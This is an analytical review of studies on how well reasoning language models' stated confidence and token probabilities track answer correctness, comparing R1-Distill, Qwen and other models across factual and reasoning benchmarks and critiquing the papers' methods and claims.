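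When probes of a trace fail the test, the problem may be in the reasoning or in the readings taken before the trace is complete. A model trained to answer after a complete trace has had little practice answering partway through, so its forced answer may make poor use of what it has already written. Checking the calibration of the forced answers at each stopping point can show where the readings start to go wrong.

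## Stated confidence after a reasoning trace

In 2025, two research groups tested whether reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than instruct models do. Both compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and they got opposite results on factual questions. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues) found that the distilled model was much better calibrated on trivia. Zeng and colleagues found that it was worse calibrated on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that both models mostly got wrong.

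Both results can be right. The groups used questions of very different difficulty and asked for confidence on different scales, and only one group let a model decline to answer.

### The case for better calibration

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, with instruct models from the same families. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview and QwQ-32B, an RL reasoning model from the Qwen team, shared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as their counterpart. GLM-Z1 and EXAONE-Deep each had a separate counterpart. Qwen3-32B can work with or without a long reasoning trace, so it served as its own counterpart.

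Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions, on which long reasoning does little to improve accuracy. The other four datasets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The team prompted each model to work out an answer, assess its confidence, and choose one of ten grades, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). R1-Distill and two of the other reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence unaided. For these models, the team added a sentence to the end of the trace to start the assessment, and the model continued from there.

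Each cell below gives the result for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct first and for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B second.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.718, 0.727 | 0.129, 0.042 | 0.176, 0.157 | 0.769, 0.782 |
| NonambigQA | 0.517, 0.491 | 0.297, 0.195 | 0.303, 0.241 | 0.720, 0.749 |
| SuperGPQA, mathematics | 0.485, 0.592 | 0.230, 0.115 | 0.295, 0.218 | 0.621, 0.677 |
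| SuperGPQA, other | 0.333, 0.401 | 0.431, 0.245 | 0.416, 0.305 | 0.522, 0.537 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 0.669, 0.785 | 0.094, 0.105 | 0.170, 0.121 | 0.806, 0.842 |
| MMLU-Pro, other | 0.560, 0.646 | 0.230, 0.039 | 0.283, 0.213 | 0.636, 0.654 |

The two factual sets are the most informative, because the models had nearly the same accuracy on them. On TriviaQA, the distilled model's ECE was a third of the instruct model's. On NonambigQA, the distilled model answered slightly fewer questions correctly but did better on all three measures of confidence.

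On the other four sets the distilled model was also 7 to 12 points more accurate, which complicates the comparison because an overconfident model's ECE improves when its accuracy rises and its confidence stays the same. One way to allow for this is to compare each Brier score with that of a constant forecast equal to the model's own accuracy $a$, which scores $a(1-a)$. The instruct model beats its constant on only two of the six sets, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro mathematics. The distilled model beats its constant on five, so its gains are not only in accuracy. But its margin on NonambigQA is narrow (0.241 against 0.250), and on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA its score of 0.305 is clearly worse than the constant's 0.240.

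Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning models were strictly better on every metric in 33 of 36 comparisons across all the models. That count is correct for the Brier score and AUROC, but the full results also include ECE for the multiple-choice sets. Including ECE reduces the count to 32, because R1-Distill had a slightly worse ECE than its counterpart on MMLU-Pro mathematics.

The October 2025 version of the paper also appears to contain a copying error. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B with thinking are different models, but their results match to three decimal places on all 24 values in the main comparison, so one set has almost certainly replaced the other. Each set counts as six wins. Without the duplicate, the count is 27 of 30 by the paper's method and 26 of 30 with ECE included. The abstract that Yoon and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, still gives 33 of 36.

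The error matters most for Qwen3, because it is the only model in the main comparison that answers with and without long reasoning on the same weights. The conclusion for Qwen3 does not depend on the duplicated figures, however, because separate results in the appendix support it. When the model chose among the ten verbal grades without seeing their numerical ranges, turning on the thinking mode reduced its ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA.

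Even the corrected count gives small and large wins equal weight. When Yoon and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA comparison on five resampled sets of 1,000 questions, AUROC varied with a standard deviation of about 0.02, which is larger than R1-Distill's AUROC advantage of 0.013 on that dataset. Its ECE advantage was 0.087, several times the variation in ECE between samples, so it is much less likely to be due to the choice of questions.

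All three losses in AUROC came on multiple-choice questions. According to Yoon and colleagues, instruct models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was not and they had to pick the closest one. An answer that matches none of the options is good evidence of a mistake, so lower confidence is the right response, although the team considers the resulting AUROC unearned. The instruct models were still far too confident, as their Brier scores show.

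### What the trace contributes

To find the source of the improvement, the team then cut traces at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of their length, and had the model give an answer and a confidence grade at each point. On the two factual sets, where accuracy changed little as the trace grew, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily on almost every measure. The instruct models showed no consistent trend, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best before they had written any reasoning.

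In one trace, R1-Distill's confidence changes while its answer stays the same. The question is who set up the Athenian council of 500, and the right answer, Cleisthenes, appears early. Confidence rises after a statement that he created the council, falls when Pericles is mentioned, and rises again when Pericles is ruled out.

Without a trace, R1-Distill had an ECE of 0.150 on TriviaQA and 0.359 on NonambigQA, both worse than the instruct model's with its usual reasoning. Fine-tuning alone therefore did not produce good confidence estimates, and the model also needed the trace. Calibration did not reliably improve when the researchers lengthened a finished trace by adding "Wait," to the end and making the model continue.

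Another experiment used GPT-4.1 to remove every passage from R1-Distill's traces in which the model tried an alternative or went back on an earlier step, leaving only the argument for the final answer. R1-Distill then read the edited trace and stated its answer and confidence again. Accuracy hardly changed, but ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161 on TriviaQA and from 0.195 to 0.341 on NonambigQA. Removing the added confidence assessment had a much smaller effect. Removing phrases such as "I think" made the model more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

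Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives and backtracking are responsible for the better calibration. Their experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that the model's stated confidence depends strongly on whether the trace contains objections. The edited trace is a one-sided case for an answer, and we would expect high confidence after such a text, whatever the reason the alternatives are missing. The experiment cannot show whether a model that never thought of those objections would be equally overconfident.

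In the last experiment, a more direct test, the team put three of R1-Distill's traces in the prompt as examples and asked three instruct models to reason in the same way. Calibration improved for all three models on both factual sets. The largest gain was for GLM-4 on NonambigQA, where ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.126 and accuracy rose from 0.596 to 0.622.

Those comparisons start from a two-turn prompt that had worked poorly for some of the instruct models. Compared with the standard prompt, the gains are smaller but mostly remain. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on TriviaQA, imitating the style from three examples reduced ECE from 0.129 with the standard prompt to 0.091, less than half of the way to R1-Distill's 0.042. On NonambigQA, the examples improved the same model's ECE and Brier score but reduced its AUROC from 0.720 to 0.696. On that dataset, however, GLM-4 with the examples had a lower ECE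 than GLM-Z1, the reasoning model from its family.

The examples show an instruct model both how to explore alternatives and a hesitant tone, and either could lower its confidence. The NeurIPS abstract's claim that the experiment fully isolates slow thinking as the source of the gains is therefore too strong.

### Better on reasoning problems, worse on facts

Zeng and colleagues tested distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on problems that depend mostly on reasoning and on two sets of factual questions. Their main prompt asked for reasoning, a best guess and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

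| Test | Instruct, 14B | Distilled, 14B | Instruct, 32B | Distilled, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.752 | 0.240 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.469 | 0.244 | 0.411 | 0.217 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.514 | 0.386 | 0.446 | 0.352 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 0.540 | 0.265 | 0.472 | 0.152 |
| SimpleQA | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.623 | 0.702 |
| FreshQA | 0.436 | 0.523 | 0.438 | 0.483 |

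At both model sizes, distillation improved calibration on all four reasoning tests and worsened it on both factual ones. Accuracy split in much the same way. The larger distilled model solved 65.7% of the AIME problems, compared with 9.67% for the instruct model. On SimpleQA, the distilled model scored 7.28% and the instruct model 5.32%.

The distilled models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better on most of the reasoning tests. At 32B, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.813 on AIME and from 0.603 to 0.798 on GPQA-Diamond. On SimpleQA, where the distilled model had a higher ECE, AUROC stayed at about 0.61.

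Zeng and colleagues concluded that errors had become harder to separate by confidence even on reasoning problems, because AUPRC-N, a score for how well low confidence picks out wrong answers, fell from 0.959 to 0.753 on AIME at 32B. But the chance level for this score is the proportion of answers that are wrong, which was about 90% for the instruct model and 34% for the distilled one. The instruct model's score is therefore only slightly better than a random ordering would get, while the distilled model's is far better. The AUROC results are a better guide because their chance level is always 0.5, and they show an improvement.

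Across the science questions, answers with longer traces had lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. ECE changed little up to about 10,000 tokens and rose modestly beyond that in the smaller models. This does not necessarily conflict with Yoon and colleagues' finding that calibration improves as a trace grows. They followed the same questions from the beginning of a trace to its end, while Zeng and colleagues compared short traces on some questions with long traces on others. Hard questions tend to produce long traces, so Zeng and colleagues' comparison mixes the effect of length with that of difficulty.

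Calibration on factual questions was better after further training and in a larger model. Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, which received reinforcement learning after distillation, had an ECE of 0.624 on SimpleQA, almost the same as the instruct model's. DeepCoder-14B-Preview improved much less on the distilled model it came from, with an ECE of 0.705 against 0.719. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.324 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.515 for DeepSeek-V3, an instruct model built on the same base model. R1 was also more accurate, at 29.7% against 21.4%. Yoon and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models' calibration advantage grew with model size. A result for a 14B distilled model may therefore be a poor guide to the largest reasoning models.

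### Questions left unanswered

On SimpleQA and FreshQA, a model can also decline to answer. Zeng and colleagues sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and found that reasoning models declined far less often. The table gives the total number of unattempted questions across both sets.

| Size | Instruct | Distilled | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
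| 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 480 | none tested | 81 |

Two other distilled models, which had started from instruct checkpoints, declined just as rarely.

Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that small reasoning models are less able to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But the models could also have been following the prompt, which asked for a "best guess" with a confidence score. A model that always guesses, but states 5% confidence when it doesn't know, follows those instructions and gives the user the information they need. Whether the extra guesses show a weakness therefore depends on how much confidence the models stated in them.

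R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's stated confidence was much too high on the questions that it attempted but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined. It was right on only 3.7% of them, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.717. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, as seems likely, its average stated confidence was about 75%. A user would have been better off with no answer to most of these questions.

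The extra attempts also affect the comparison of ECE, because Zeng and colleagues left unattempted questions out of their calibration figures. The instruct model's score on SimpleQA covers only the questions it answered, while the distilled model's score covers nearly all of them, including many hard ones. On the factual questions that both models attempted, the instruct model was 17.4% accurate and the distilled model 17.5%, but the distilled model still had the higher ECE, 0.640 against 0.591. Differences in which questions the models attempted therefore account for some of the difference in calibration but not all of it.

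DeepSeek-R1 also attempted many questions that DeepSeek-V3 had declined, and was right on 11.4% of them, with an ECE of 0.371. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the ECE, so its average confidence on these questions was at most 49%. It was still very overconfident, but much less confident than the smaller distilled models.

Reasoning training does not always reduce abstention. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which OpenAI's o1 declined to answer more often than GPT-4o, an instruct model, and was better calibrated on factual questions. They suggest that the drop in abstention may come from a weakness in the training methods used for open models at the time. The o1 comparison fits that view, but OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training to show which part preserved the tendency to decline.

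### The effect of the answer scale

The results depend heavily on the ten-grade scale. Yoon and colleagues repeated the factual tests with a prompt that asked for a plain probability, such as 0.95, which is much closer to the scale Zeng and colleagues used. The table shows the results on NonambigQA. Each cell lists the instruct model (or Qwen3 without thinking) first and the reasoning model second.

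| Pair | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, R1-Distill | 0.374, 0.380 | 0.387, 0.359 | 0.672, 0.770 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 0.217, 0.306 | 0.285, 0.303 | 0.702, 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct, EXAONE-Deep | 0.357, 0.330 | 0.367, 0.329 | 0.647, 0.796 |
| Qwen3 without thinking, with thinking | 0.379, 0.380 | 0.448, 0.364 | 0.659, 0.725 |

With plain probabilities, R1-Distill's large advantage in ECE disappears. Its ECE is very slightly worse than the instruct model's on NonambigQA and only slightly better on TriviaQA, 0.184 compared with 0.195. Three of the four reasoning models have no advantage in ECE on NonambigQA, and GLM-Z1 is clearly worse than its counterpart. All four still have a much better AUROC, which means they separate right answers from wrong ones better than the instruct models do, but the probabilities they state are too high.

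Yoon and colleagues consider plain probabilities a poor way to get confidence from language models, and both kinds of model did worse with them. That may be a good reason to use grades in practice, but the grades are not a neutral test, because changing the scale affected the two kinds of model differently. A researcher who asked only for percentages would have concluded that distillation barely improves ECE on factual questions.

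A third version of the prompt kept the names of the grades but left out their numerical ranges. The paper states that the reasoning models were better on every metric in this test, but GLM-Z1 had a higher ECE than its counterpart on TriviaQA, as did EXAONE-Deep on NonambigQA, each by less than 0.01. R1-Distill kept its advantage on both sets.

### Difficulty and the choice of baseline

Question difficulty accounts for another part of the conflict. In the graded test on TriviaQA, R1-Distill rarely chose a grade below 55%, which does little harm to calibration when the model is right 73% of the time. On NonambigQA, where it was right 49% of the time, its ECE was almost five times as high as on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, where only about 7% of its answers were right, a model that always gave 55% would be overconfident by almost 50 points.

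The difficulty of SimpleQA explains why the distilled model's ECE is so high there, but it does not fully explain why the two models' order reverses, because the questions are hard for the instruct model too. Running SimpleQA with the ten grades, and requiring both models to answer every question, would show how much of the reversal remains.

The instruct model's score also depends on how the researcher asks for its confidence. In another prompt, called *self-reflection*, Zeng and colleagues asked for an answer, then showed the model the problem and its solution in a second round and asked it to evaluate them. The table compares the ECE of the two 32B models under the main prompt and this one.

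| Test | Instruct, main prompt | Distilled, main prompt | Instruct, self-reflection | Distilled, self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.289 | 0.193 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.382 | 0.189 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.446 | 0.352 | 0.382 | 0.370 |
| SimpleQA | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.506 | 0.725 |

On AIME, the second round removed most of the instruct model's miscalibration and reduced the benefit of distillation from 0.512 to 0.096. On SuperGPQA, almost no benefit remained. On SimpleQA, the second round improved the instruct model's calibration and slightly worsened the distilled model's, so the gap between them grew from 0.079 to 0.219. Much of the apparent improvement from distillation on AIME therefore depends on asking the instruct model for its confidence in the same reply as its answer.

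Yoon and colleagues also tried several alternative prompts for their instruct models, including one that asked for four candidate answers with a confidence for each and one that asked for a confidence after each of four reasoning steps. With both of these prompts, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct still had a worse ECE and Brier score than R1-Distill on the factual sets. EXAONE-Deep's advantage was less robust. When the prompt asked for confidence after each step, its instruct counterpart had a lower ECE on NonambigQA (0.269 against 0.288) and a slightly lower Brier score.

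Without the sentence that started its confidence assessment, the distilled model's AUROC fell to 0.763 on TriviaQA and 0.718 on NonambigQA, just below the instruct model's 0.769 and 0.720. Its AUROC was also slightly lower than the instruct model's when the team sampled tokens at random, as R1-Distill's developers recommend, instead of always taking the most probable one. Averaged over five runs, it was 0.767 and 0.716. In both tests, the distilled model's ECE and Brier score remained better than the instruct model's. With the ten grades, R1-Distill's confidence on factual questions therefore matches its accuracy more closely than the instruct model's does, but its advantage in ranking correct answers above wrong ones is fragile.

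### Sharper confidence or less extreme confidence

A change in ECE does not show whether a model has become more or less confident. It can improve because the model states lower confidence or because it gives more right answers. The published figures are enough to tell these apart in most cases. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so

$$\text{average confidence} \le \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE}$$

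The two sides are equal when the model is not underconfident in any bin. Most of these models are overconfident enough that the sum is a good estimate of their average confidence. For R1-Distill on TriviaQA with the ten grades, where the model was close to calibrated, the sum is only an upper limit. The table gives the sum for the 32B instruct and distilled models.

| Test | Scale | Instruct | Distilled |
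|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0 to 100% | 84.9% | 89.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0 to 100% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| SuperGPQA | 0 to 100% | 75.8% | 83.3% |
| LiveBench | 0 to 100% | 89.9% | 88.5% |
| SimpleQA and FreshQA, questions both attempted | 0 to 100% | 76.5% | 81.5% |
| TriviaQA | ten grades | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| NonambigQA | ten grades | 81.4% | 68.6% |
| TriviaQA | 0 to 1 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| NonambigQA | 0 to 1 | 89.8% | 85.7% |

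On AIME, the distilled model's stated confidence was about 5 points higher than the instruct model's, while its accuracy was 56 points higher. Its much better ECE therefore came from solving more problems. GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In the results of Zeng and colleagues, ECE on reasoning problems improved mostly because the distilled model was better at mathematics and science, although its higher AUROC indicates that its confidence was also more informative.

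The factual questions that both models attempted show the clearest case of sharper confidence in either study. The two models were equally accurate, but the distilled one stated about 5 points more confidence, which was unjustified. At 14B, the distilled model stated about 7 points more confidence, although it was slightly less accurate.

On the ten-grade scale, the distilled model, R1-Distill, gave less extreme confidence than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which chose one of the top two grades for more than 80% of the TriviaQA questions. R1-Distill spread its choices more widely, which made it better calibrated because its accuracy was almost the same. When R1-Distill gave its confidence as a plain probability on the same questions, its average confidence was about 14 points higher on TriviaQA and 17 points higher on NonambigQA than with the grades. Changing the scale shifted R1-Distill's confidence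 by more than the two models differed on either scale.

The direction of the effect can also reverse with model size. On the four reasoning tests, the 14B distilled model stated 1 to 7 points less confidence than its instruct counterpart, by the same estimate, while the 32B distilled model stated more confidence than its counterpart on three of the four. Neither study supports a general claim that distillation makes stated confidence sharper.

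These experiments provide little evidence about trace noise. Across Yoon and colleagues' five sampled runs of R1-Distill, the standard deviation of ECE was 0.001, so the average over 1,000 questions is stable. The confidence for any single question could still change a great deal from run to run, since increases on some questions would cancel decreases on others. Zeng and colleagues ran AIME and the LiveBench puzzles five times but report only the combined results. Measuring trace noise would require the spread of stated confidence on each question and whether each run's answer was right.

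## Token probabilities after a reasoning trace

When a model answers at once with a single option, the probability it assigns to the answer token (its token-level confidence) is a better guide than its stated confidence to whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports AUROCs for four models tested this way, ranging from 0.62 to 0.80 for token-level confidence and from 0.50 to 0.68 for stated confidence. After a reasoning trace, token-level confidence loses much of this advantage, because the answer token mostly repeats a conclusion that the trace has already reached.

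### Agreement with the trace

Suppose a trace ends with "so the answer is B" and the model must now produce a letter. B is easy to predict because almost any text that reaches this point continues with it. The training loss is lowest when the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1, so training pushes the probability of B towards 1. The R1-Distill training set probably strengthens this tendency. DeepSeek's team kept only reasoning samples with correct final answers, so the students saw few examples, if any, in which the final answer contradicted the trace. Learning to write B after such a conclusion doesn't teach a model how often such conclusions are correct. The model can therefore give B a probability of 99.9% whether or not the trace contains a mistake.

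In an experiment that swapped reasoning traces between models, the answers closely followed the traces. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had seven reasoning models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, answer questions after reading traces from each of the seven in turn. The questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On one set of questions, MNLI, the models' accuracy before any trace ranged from 43.7% to 73.4%. After reading traces from Qwen3-30B, all seven scored 64.4%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the most accurate without a trace, fell from 73.4% to 60.9% with traces from Olmo-3-32B, a weaker reasoner, and every other model also scored 60.9% with those traces. The model that wrote the trace accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy, and the model that read it accounted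 for 0.1%.

The probability of the answer token is thus a reading of $p(a \mid x, r)$, which depends on one particular trace, while the model's overall probability $p(a \mid x)$ is the average of such readings over all the traces it might write. Take a question with four options, on which 70% of a model's traces conclude B and 30% conclude C:

| Conclusion of the trace | Share of traces | Probability of B | Probability of C |
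|---|---|---|---|
| B | 70% | 0.998 | 0.001 |
| C | 30% | 0.001 | 0.998 |

The overall probability of B is $0.7 \times 0.998 + 0.3 \times 0.001$, or 0.699, but no single trace gives a reading near 70%. Seven users in ten see B with 99.8% confidence, and the other three see C with 99.8% confidence. The readings for B have a variance of 0.21, and by the variance identity, the expected Brier score of a single trace includes all of it.

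A researcher has to sample more traces and count how many reach that answer to estimate the 70% share. The standard error of the estimate is about 14 percentage points with 10 traces and about 5 with 100.

If an instruct model answers with a letter at once and a distilled model answers after a reasoning trace, the distilled model's token probabilities will be more concentrated on one letter, even if the two models are equally uncertain overall. The difference would come from measuring one model before any reasoning and the other after it. A fair test would give both models a trace, or compare how often each model gives each answer across repeated samples.

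### The options that the trace rejected

A trace might still influence how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. To test this, Chen and colleagues used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which each question has labels from 100 people, who often disagree. If 60 people chose "neutral", 35 "entailment" and 5 "contradiction", a model that represents the ambiguity well should rank the options in that order and give them probabilities close to 60%, 35% and 5%.

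The traces had much less influence on how the models ranked the options than on their top answer. On MNLI, the source of the trace explained 13.1% of the variation in how well the models' ranking matched the annotators', while the model that read the trace explained 71.1%. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the figures were 3.3% and 81.7%. When a trace ends with "neutral", whether "entailment" or "contradiction" comes second depends mostly on which model reads it. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning determines the top answer but has little effect on the probabilities of the alternatives.

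Chen and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' full distributions and those of the annotators. Reasoning reduced this distance slightly in 19 of 21 cases, including all six for the R1-Distill models. The reading model again explained most of the variation on MNLI (83.3%, against 8.7% for the trace), but this result is less secure because they calculated probabilities by dividing each option's raw score by the sum of the scores, instead of using the softmax. With scores of 30, 20 and 18, their method gives 44%, 29% and 26%, while the softmax gives the first option more than 99.99%, so their probabilities cannot show saturation.

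Dividing by the sum also makes the result depend on the general level of a model's scores. Adding 20 to all three scores leaves the softmax unchanged but lowers the first option's share of the sum from 44% to 39%. A model with generally high scores would therefore appear to have a flatter distribution, whatever it had read, and some of the 83.3% may be due to this. The team repeated the MNLI analysis using a softmax with a temperature of 10, which the general level does not affect. The trace's contribution rose to 13.3% and the model's fell to 77.1%. This problem does not affect the results on ordering, because neither method changes which option has the higher score.

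The team cut traces at ten points and forced an answer at each to see when the trace starts to determine the answer. On MNLI, the source of the trace explained 4% of the variation in accuracy halfway through, 65% at nine tenths, and 99.5% at the end. Chen and colleagues attribute the late jump to the explicit conclusion that usually ends a trace. The data fit that explanation, but they did not test it by deleting only the conclusion.

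### Reading the probability before the trace ends

If the conclusion of the trace causes the saturation, one remedy is to measure the probabilities just before it. Kumaran notes that final-answer probabilities in reasoning models can be "heavily saturated", and on two tests cut each trace at 95% of its length. Kumaran then gave the model the shortened trace in a separate prompt, asked for its current answer, and recorded the probabilities of the options.

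The right place to cut the trace depends on the questions. On a hard subset of SuperGPQA, the models often had not settled on an answer 95% of the way through the trace. Token-level confidence at that point had an AUROC of about 0.52 for Gemini 3 Flash, which is near chance, so Kumaran measured it after the complete trace instead, where the AUROC was 0.58. A reading taken too early misses the reasoning, and one taken too late mostly repeats the conclusion. No fixed percentage avoids both problems.

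The table gives the AUROC for the two reasoning models whose token probabilities were available. The SimpleQA questions had four options, unlike the free-text version that Zeng and colleagues used. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions with free-text answers. For these, Kumaran used the probability of the generated answer.

| Model | Test | Token-level confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
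| Gemini 3 Flash | SimpleQA | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | SuperGPQA, hard | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | MMLU-Pro | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | SuperGPQA, hard | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Qwen3-235B also answered two of the tests without thinking. Its token-level confidence then had an AUROC of 0.73 on SimpleQA and 0.71 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.56 and 0.54 after a trace. Both modes use the same weights, so training cannot explain the drop. Thinking changes which questions a model gets wrong, and some of the drop may occur because the remaining errors are harder to detect. The loss is not universal, since Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.74 on MMLU-Pro when its confidence was measured near the end of its trace.

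### What stated confidence tracks

Stated confidence was the better guide in four of the seven rows, but the main result of Kumaran's study concerns what it measures. After a model had answered and stated its confidence, a new prompt showed it the question and its answer (with the trace, for reasoning models) and offered a choice. It could commit to the answer, which would then go to a user, or abstain. The prompt for stated confidence had not mentioned this choice. For each kind of confidence, Kumaran calculated how well it predicted the choice and how well it predicted correctness, then took the difference:

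$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Four reasoning models took four tests each. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right. The median difference was 0.16. For token-level confidence, the difference was close to zero.

A positive difference can arise if a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. Its confidence will then predict abstention very well, even if that confidence reflects only noisy evidence about the truth. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that token-level confidence could account for. In the models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better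 than chance, with a median of 0.49. Something other than evidence about the answer was therefore affecting both the stated confidence and the later choice.

The argument is weaker for reasoning models, because their token-level confidence is a poor measure of the evidence, so removing it removes little of that evidence. The same trace was also in the model's context both times, so an assured tone in the trace could have both raised stated confidence and discouraged abstention. Kumaran did not test the R1-Distill models, but Zeng and colleagues' results for them would fit the same pattern, since the 32B distilled model declined far fewer factual questions than its instruct counterpart and stated higher confidence on those that both attempted.

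### Confidence averaged over the whole trace

A trace contains thousands of tokens, and the model gave each one a probability. Averaging over all of them avoids relying on one saturated reading. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use such scores to choose among many traces for the same question, in a method called DeepConf. At each position $i$, they take the $k$ most probable tokens and compute

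$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

where $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$th of these tokens. The trace's score is the average over its $N$ tokens:

$$C_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i$$

A high value means high confidence, even though the minus sign makes the formula look like a measure of uncertainty. When one token takes nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, which the minus sign turns into a high score. With $k = 3$, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 3.08, while probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11.

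An average over a long trace can hide a short stretch where the reasoning went wrong. Fu and colleagues therefore also average over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens, and score the trace by its lowest window average or the mean of the lowest tenth. Another score, *tail confidence*, averages over only the last 2,048 tokens. The method then chooses the answer by a vote across traces, weighting each trace's answer by its score. It can first discard all but the highest-scoring 10% or 90% of traces.

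The table shows the percentage of problems solved from two mathematics competitions, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Each vote uses 512 traces. DeepSeek-8B is a distilled reasoning model, made by training Qwen3-8B on traces from a later version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Test | One trace | Plain vote | Weighted by average | Top 10% by tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME | 76.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
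| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Weighting votes by the whole-trace average adds almost nothing. In the results Fu and colleagues report, its largest gain over a plain vote was 0.4 points. Keeping only the traces with the most confident endings has a varied effect. The distilled model gained 14 points on HMMT, while GPT-OSS-120B lost 4. The headline result of 99.9% on AIME 2025 amounts to about one more problem solved out of 30.

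DeepConf can also save computation. It first generates 16 complete traces for a question and uses their scores to set a threshold. It then stops any later trace as soon as its windowed confidence drops below the threshold, and stops sampling new traces once the votes largely agree. This reduced generated tokens by up to 84.7%.

### Confidence or length

Shorter traces are more often correct, at least when a model answers the same question many times, so a score that reflected only length would also appear to detect errors. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tests for this in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest R1-Distill model. The model wrote 16 traces for each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 school problems from GSM8K. Mallappa compared right and wrong traces for the same problem, leaving out those that hit the 8,192-token limit without an answer.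 The table gives the AUROC of DeepConf's lowest-window score and of length alone, with shorter traces ranked higher.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict, the rest was no better than chance. The same happened with average confidence over the whole trace.

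Part of the explanation is that the minimum of a fluctuating series tends to be lower when the series is longer. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would nearly eliminate this effect if confidence varied independently from token to token. But confidence drifts slowly, and a moving average preserves slow drifts. In long MATH500 traces, the lowest-window score fell by 0.74 as the amount of text considered grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which removes the drift but keeps the values, the score fell by only 0.15.

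Selecting traces by any of the confidence scores did not consistently improve the vote. Stopping low-confidence traces early did not help either. With half the full compute on MATH500, the best stopping rule reached 88.4% accuracy, while sampling fewer traces reached 90.0%.

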